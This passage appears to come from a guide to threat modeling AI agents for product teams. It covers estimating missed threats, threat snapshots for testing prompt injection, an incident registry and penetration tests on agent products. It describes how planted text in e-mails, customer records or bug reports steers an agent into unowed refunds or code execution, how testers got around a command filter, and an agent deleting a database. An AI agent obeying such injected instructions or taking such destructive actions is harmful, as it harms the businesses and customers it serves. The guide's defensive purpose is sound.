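With lists this short, one match more or fewer changes the estimate considerably. With five matches instead of six, the estimate is 24 threats in total, with seven missing. With seven matches, it is about 17 in total, with two missing. Someone has to decide whether "hidden text in a PDF triggers a refund" and "an attacker steers the agent" are the same threat, and people can disagree about that as easily as about ratings.

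A shared blind spot causes a bigger problem. The formula assumes that every threat is equally easy to find and that one group finding a threat makes the other group no more likely to find it. Suppose nobody in either group understands prompt injection, and there are 15 more threats that only someone who does would think of. The groups still find 12 and 10 threats with 6 in common, so the estimate is still 20. But the true total is 35, so the team has missed 19 threats instead of 4.

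El Emam and Laitenberger's simulations show how badly this can go. In one set-up, two equally capable inspectors look for 30 defects, 20 of which are very hard for both to see. On average, they find about 12. The basic formula would put the total at roughly 15, which makes the inspection look nearly complete. The researchers then used Chapman's version to decide whether the inspectors had found at least 57% of the defects or should look again. That decision was right in only 19 of 1,000 simulated inspections.

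Tests with real people support the warning. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) used data from software professionals at NASA who had inspected requirements documents with known defects. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the estimates was accurate enough, and some were far too low. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults, and proposed a correction based on experience from earlier inspections.

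Different groups of non-specialists probably have some of the same blind spots about agents. The students who applied STRIDE to a newspaper system showed no pattern of shared blind spots, but they had a catalogue of threats to guide them. At the small firm with the e-mail system, a developer said that prompt injection had been a real eye-opener, so two groups from a team like that could easily both have missed it.

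A team should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum. An estimate of ten missing threats is a good reason to hold another session, but a team shouldn't stop just because the estimate is one or two. Giving the groups different prompts, such as PHANTOM-B for one and OWASP's list for the other, would probably turn up more threats. It would also spoil the estimate, and El Emam and Laitenberger advise against having the two inspectors look for different things. But finding more threats is usually more important than accurately estimating how many are missing.

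### Practising on an application with known flaws

A team can look for its blind spots by threat modeling an application whose flaws someone else has already listed. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* used two deliberately vulnerable applications, one a mock bank with an AI customer support agent. Two tools generated threats from only diagrams and descriptions of the applications, and an expert then checked which of the 70 known flaws those threats covered.

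| | Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool | ThreMoLIA, with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All known flaws (70) | 39 | 65 |
| Flaws in the AI customer support (10) | 0 | 10 |

ThreMoLIA's developers ran this comparison themselves, combined the results of two runs for the bank, and did not count false threats. The Microsoft tool's result is more useful here. The tool covered more than half of all the flaws, so its output might have looked good enough, but it missed every flaw that involved AI.

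The study scored tools, but a product team could spend one session on the pretend bank and score itself the same way. A team that found most of the ordinary flaws but only two of the ten in the customer support agent would know what to study before returning to its own agent. A good score would be less informative, because planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Briand and colleagues mention this objection to an older technique, in which developers added errors to programs to estimate how many real ones remained.

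### Comparing the list with published incidents

Incidents at other companies can suggest threats that nobody on the team would have imagined. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) contains 487 records of events involving AI agents and similar systems that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record includes a source and a supporting quotation. The registry separates harm that happened from harm that someone showed to be possible, so it counts the Replit deletion as real and EchoLeak as demonstrated.

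| How the event became known | Records | Real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks or attempts in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failures without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaws reported to the vendor or disclosed by it | 199 | 2 |
| Demonstrations by researchers | 86 | 3 |

The 92 failures without an attacker deserve attention because security lists and tests tend to omit them. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. Every InjecAgent case starts with an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database by mistake. Together, the cases cover only three of the registry's 12 kinds of attack surface.

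The registry links its records to OWASP's ten agentic risks where they apply, so a champion can start with the risks the team's list covers least. Reading 20 records at three minutes each takes an hour. For each record, the champion asks whether something similar could happen at the lamp shop and whether it is already on the list.

The shop can't learn from the registry how likely any of this is. Kumar and colleagues warn against using it to estimate failure rates, since nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble or how many failures stayed secret. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts, found no standard for reporting security incidents involving agents. It also notes that fairly few incidents have been documented in real operation so far, partly because attackers prefer cheaper methods such as phishing and stolen passwords.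 And because agents combine tools and data while they run, the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing or at any other company.

The shop's own near misses are therefore worth recording too. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend logging the agent's messages, tool use, and memory reads and writes, because nobody can reconstruct these afterwards. They point out that the EU's AI Act requires the logs it covers to be kept for at least six months, but that an attacker who plants instructions bit by bit may go unnoticed for longer.

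### Turning threats into tests

The tickets for leaked addresses and repeated refunds already include tests that bypass the model and check whether a tool refuses a forbidden request. The team may also want to know how often the model would make such a request, especially for a threat that no tool limit covers. They could measure this by running the whole agent against a live mailbox, but that is slow and messy.

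Bazinska and colleagues offer a smaller unit, the threat snapshot, which describes one attack on one call to the model. Because the surrounding program sends the model everything it needs with each call, a tester can recreate a single moment in the agent's work without reproducing the earlier steps. The next table applies the parts of a snapshot to the empty row from the first check.

| Part of the snapshot | Support agent (invented) |
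|---|---|
| What the agent does | Answers customers and requests refunds |
| The moment of the attack | The model has the e-mail and the customer's record and is about to choose a tool |
| Everything the model receives | Standing instructions, tool descriptions, a harmless test e-mail and a test record |
| The attacker's route and aim | Text in the customer's record; a refund that nobody is owed |
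| Where the attack text goes | The delivery notes in the test record |
| How to score the output | 1 if the model requests a refund, 0 if it does not |

The team has to be precise to fill in the last row. "The agent might be manipulated" is too vague to score, but a developer can automatically check for an unjustified refund request.

Testing some threats takes several snapshots. If the shop switched saved notes back on, one snapshot could test whether the model copies a stranger's instruction into a note, and another could test whether it obeys that note in a later session. If the first happened in 10% of runs and the second in 20%, the whole attack would work about 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of the time, assuming the two steps are independent. The team could stop the attack by preventing either step.

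Bazinska and colleagues used snapshots to compare 34 models. They turned ten situations into a public game, collected 194,331 unique attacks from players, and chose strong ones for the benchmark. Models that reasoned before answering resisted attacks better, but larger models were no safer than smaller ones. Those models are now old, but a team can still learn from how the researchers collected their attacks. A developer who writes three hostile messages in an afternoon is a weak attacker, and fixed attacks make a defence look stronger than it is, as the tests with adapted attacks showed.

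Snapshots also leave out the system around the model. They show whether the model calls the refund tool, not whether the tool would pay the refund, so the shop needs to test both the model and the tool. One run after each change is enough for the tool, but a model can give a different answer each time, so Bazinska and colleagues repeated every attack.

### What 100 clean runs show

Suppose the team runs the delivery-notes snapshot 100 times and the model never requests a refund. As with the 300 old e-mails, the failure rate could still be above zero. An agent with a 3% failure rate would pass all 100 runs about 4.8% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰), so the team can rule out only rates of about 3% or more with 95% confidence. It can't rule out a 2% rate, because such an agent would pass all 100 runs about 13% of the time.

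Statisticians call the shortcut for this the rule of three. After n runs without a failure, the highest plausible rate is about 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in the 100 runs would raise the highest plausible rate to about 4.7%.

These limits apply only to what the team tested. One hundred runs of the same message are weak evidence about a reworded one, and they don't cover a new model version, a longer conversation or a different set of tools. Attackers keep looking for a message that works rather than picking messages at random, so a limit measured on one attack text applies to that text and not to the agent's safety in general. A single failure, however, is enough to prove that the threat is real.

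### Paying someone to attack the agent

In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two such tests from 2025 on commercial agent products. One product was an assistant that read bug reports and proposed fixes, and the other was a platform on which customers built their own agents. The testers were able to run their own code on the servers behind both.

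Eykholt and colleagues found similar weaknesses in company products and free public software, though they had expected that stricter reviews might leave the products with fewer or subtler ones. Most of the weaknesses were long familiar from other systems. Afterwards, they asked the developers which protections they had relied on. The bug assistant's team regarded a user's request for help with a bug report as consent to anything the assistant then did. But a report could contain instructions that the model received and the user never saw on screen. The team also relied on a filter for dangerous commands, which the testers got around, and on servers that had been safe enough for ordinary programs. Monitoring raised no alarm because the agent's actions came from inside the company's own systems.

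A design review with the nine plain questions could have foreseen part of this.

| Finding | What a design review could have asked |
|---|---|
| A stranger's bug report could steer the assistant | Who can write what it reads? |
| The user could not see what the model saw | Does the person who approves see the same text as the model? |
| The command filter had gaps | Does it need to run commands at all? |
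| The assistant's server could reach other customers' code | What could someone reach by taking over the agent? |
| Monitoring missed the activity | Who would notice a failure? |
| On the second product, data from one session was still there in later ones | Does anything remain after a session ends? |

These questions are easier to write after reading the findings. Even if a team had asked the last one, it might have received a confident wrong answer, because someone had to look inside the running system to find the leftover data. It also took a tester to find the exact gaps in the filter. But if the team had written down the argument about consent as its reason for dismissing a threat, a reviewer could have challenged it without touching the software.

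A threat model also makes a penetration test more efficient. Eykholt and colleagues began both tests by listing who might attack and what they would want. They also had the bug assistant's code and a diagram of its servers, which they say sped up the work but weren't essential. The lamp shop can give a tester its one-page description, its list of threats and its assumptions, and ask the tester to look for threats independently before reading the list.

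Eykholt and colleagues argue that agents have become too complex for typical developers to secure, and that telling developers to build securely no longer helps much. This conclusion applies to champions as well. They want researchers to supply ready-made protections, such as a hardened sandbox that a developer can add with a simple call, so that nobody has to become an expert in prompt injection first.

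This makes sense for the weaknesses they found in the servers, which were much the same in both products and had little to do with either agent's purpose. It works less well for the lamp shop's refunds. A sandbox supplier doesn't know that the shop should refund each order only once, so someone who understands the business still has to set that limit. Ready-made protections also need safe default settings. In February 2026, Eykholt and colleagues examined OpenClaw, the agent that runs on a user's own computer. It offered a sandbox, but its main session ran outside the sandbox by default, and its many overlapping permission rules were easy to get wrong.

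### When to reopen the threat model

Each of these checks describes the agent only as it was on the day of the check. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop of 30 experts, who left two research questions open: when a single approval is enough, and who should reassess an agent after an update. A product team can't wait for the answers, but five kinds of change are easy to recognise.

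| Change | Example at the lamp shop (invented) | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The agent can edit customer records | The screening for dangerous combinations, and a new row in the first check |
| New model | The supplier replaces the current version | All snapshots; tests that bypass the model still hold |
| New data source | The agent reads product reviews | Who can write it, and what the agent could do with a hostile one |
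| New memory | Saved notes come back | Threats that begin in one session and do harm in another |
| Wider permissions | Refunds under 50 euros no longer need approval | The residual risk, and who accepts it |

Most of these changes need 15 minutes on the affected rows, not another full session. Noticing them is harder. Developers can add the five kinds of change to the form they fill in whenever they alter the agent's code, but a supplier may update a model without any change to that code, so nobody would fill in the form. The shop can ask for a fixed version if the supplier offers one, and otherwise run its snapshots once a month. The shop should also reopen the threat model after a serious incident or near miss, even if nothing about the agent has changed.

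### Does threat modeling lead to fewer vulnerabilities?

No study seems to have shown that threat modeling by product teams leads to fewer vulnerabilities later, in agents or in ordinary software. The closest evidence is still Stevens and colleagues' work with New York City's cyber defenders, although it had no comparison group and did not involve product teams. The defenders placed their new measures where the city had had no defences, so the researchers could credit each blocked intrusion to a particular measure.

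Such evidence is hard to collect because companies tend to examine their riskiest products most closely, and people who look harder find more flaws. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022) found that software packages with better security practices had more reported vulnerabilities. The practices are unlikely to have caused the flaws, and well-run projects may be better at finding and reporting their own. The paper calls for more data and for controls for other factors.

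Price suggests in *Measuring the ROI of threat modeling* that a company could wait 12 to 18 months after a launch, then compare how many flaws outside researchers reported in components with and without a threat model. It could also check how many of its critical incidents involved components that nobody had threat modeled. Price offers no data and works for Shostack + Associates, which sells advice on such programmes.

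The second measure can also mislead. In Price's example, 95% of critical incidents occur in components without a threat model. That would be strong evidence if half of all components had one, but if only 5% did, chance alone would produce the same figure. A company with many products could get better evidence by randomly choosing which teams start first, then counting serious flaws in both groups before the remaining teams start.

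The lamp shop has only one agent, so it has nothing to compare. It can still look up each later problem in its threat model. If the problem was listed and the product manager had accepted it, that decision may need revising. If a safeguard failed, its test was too weak. If nobody had listed the problem, the team should ask what else the same people would have missed for the same reason.
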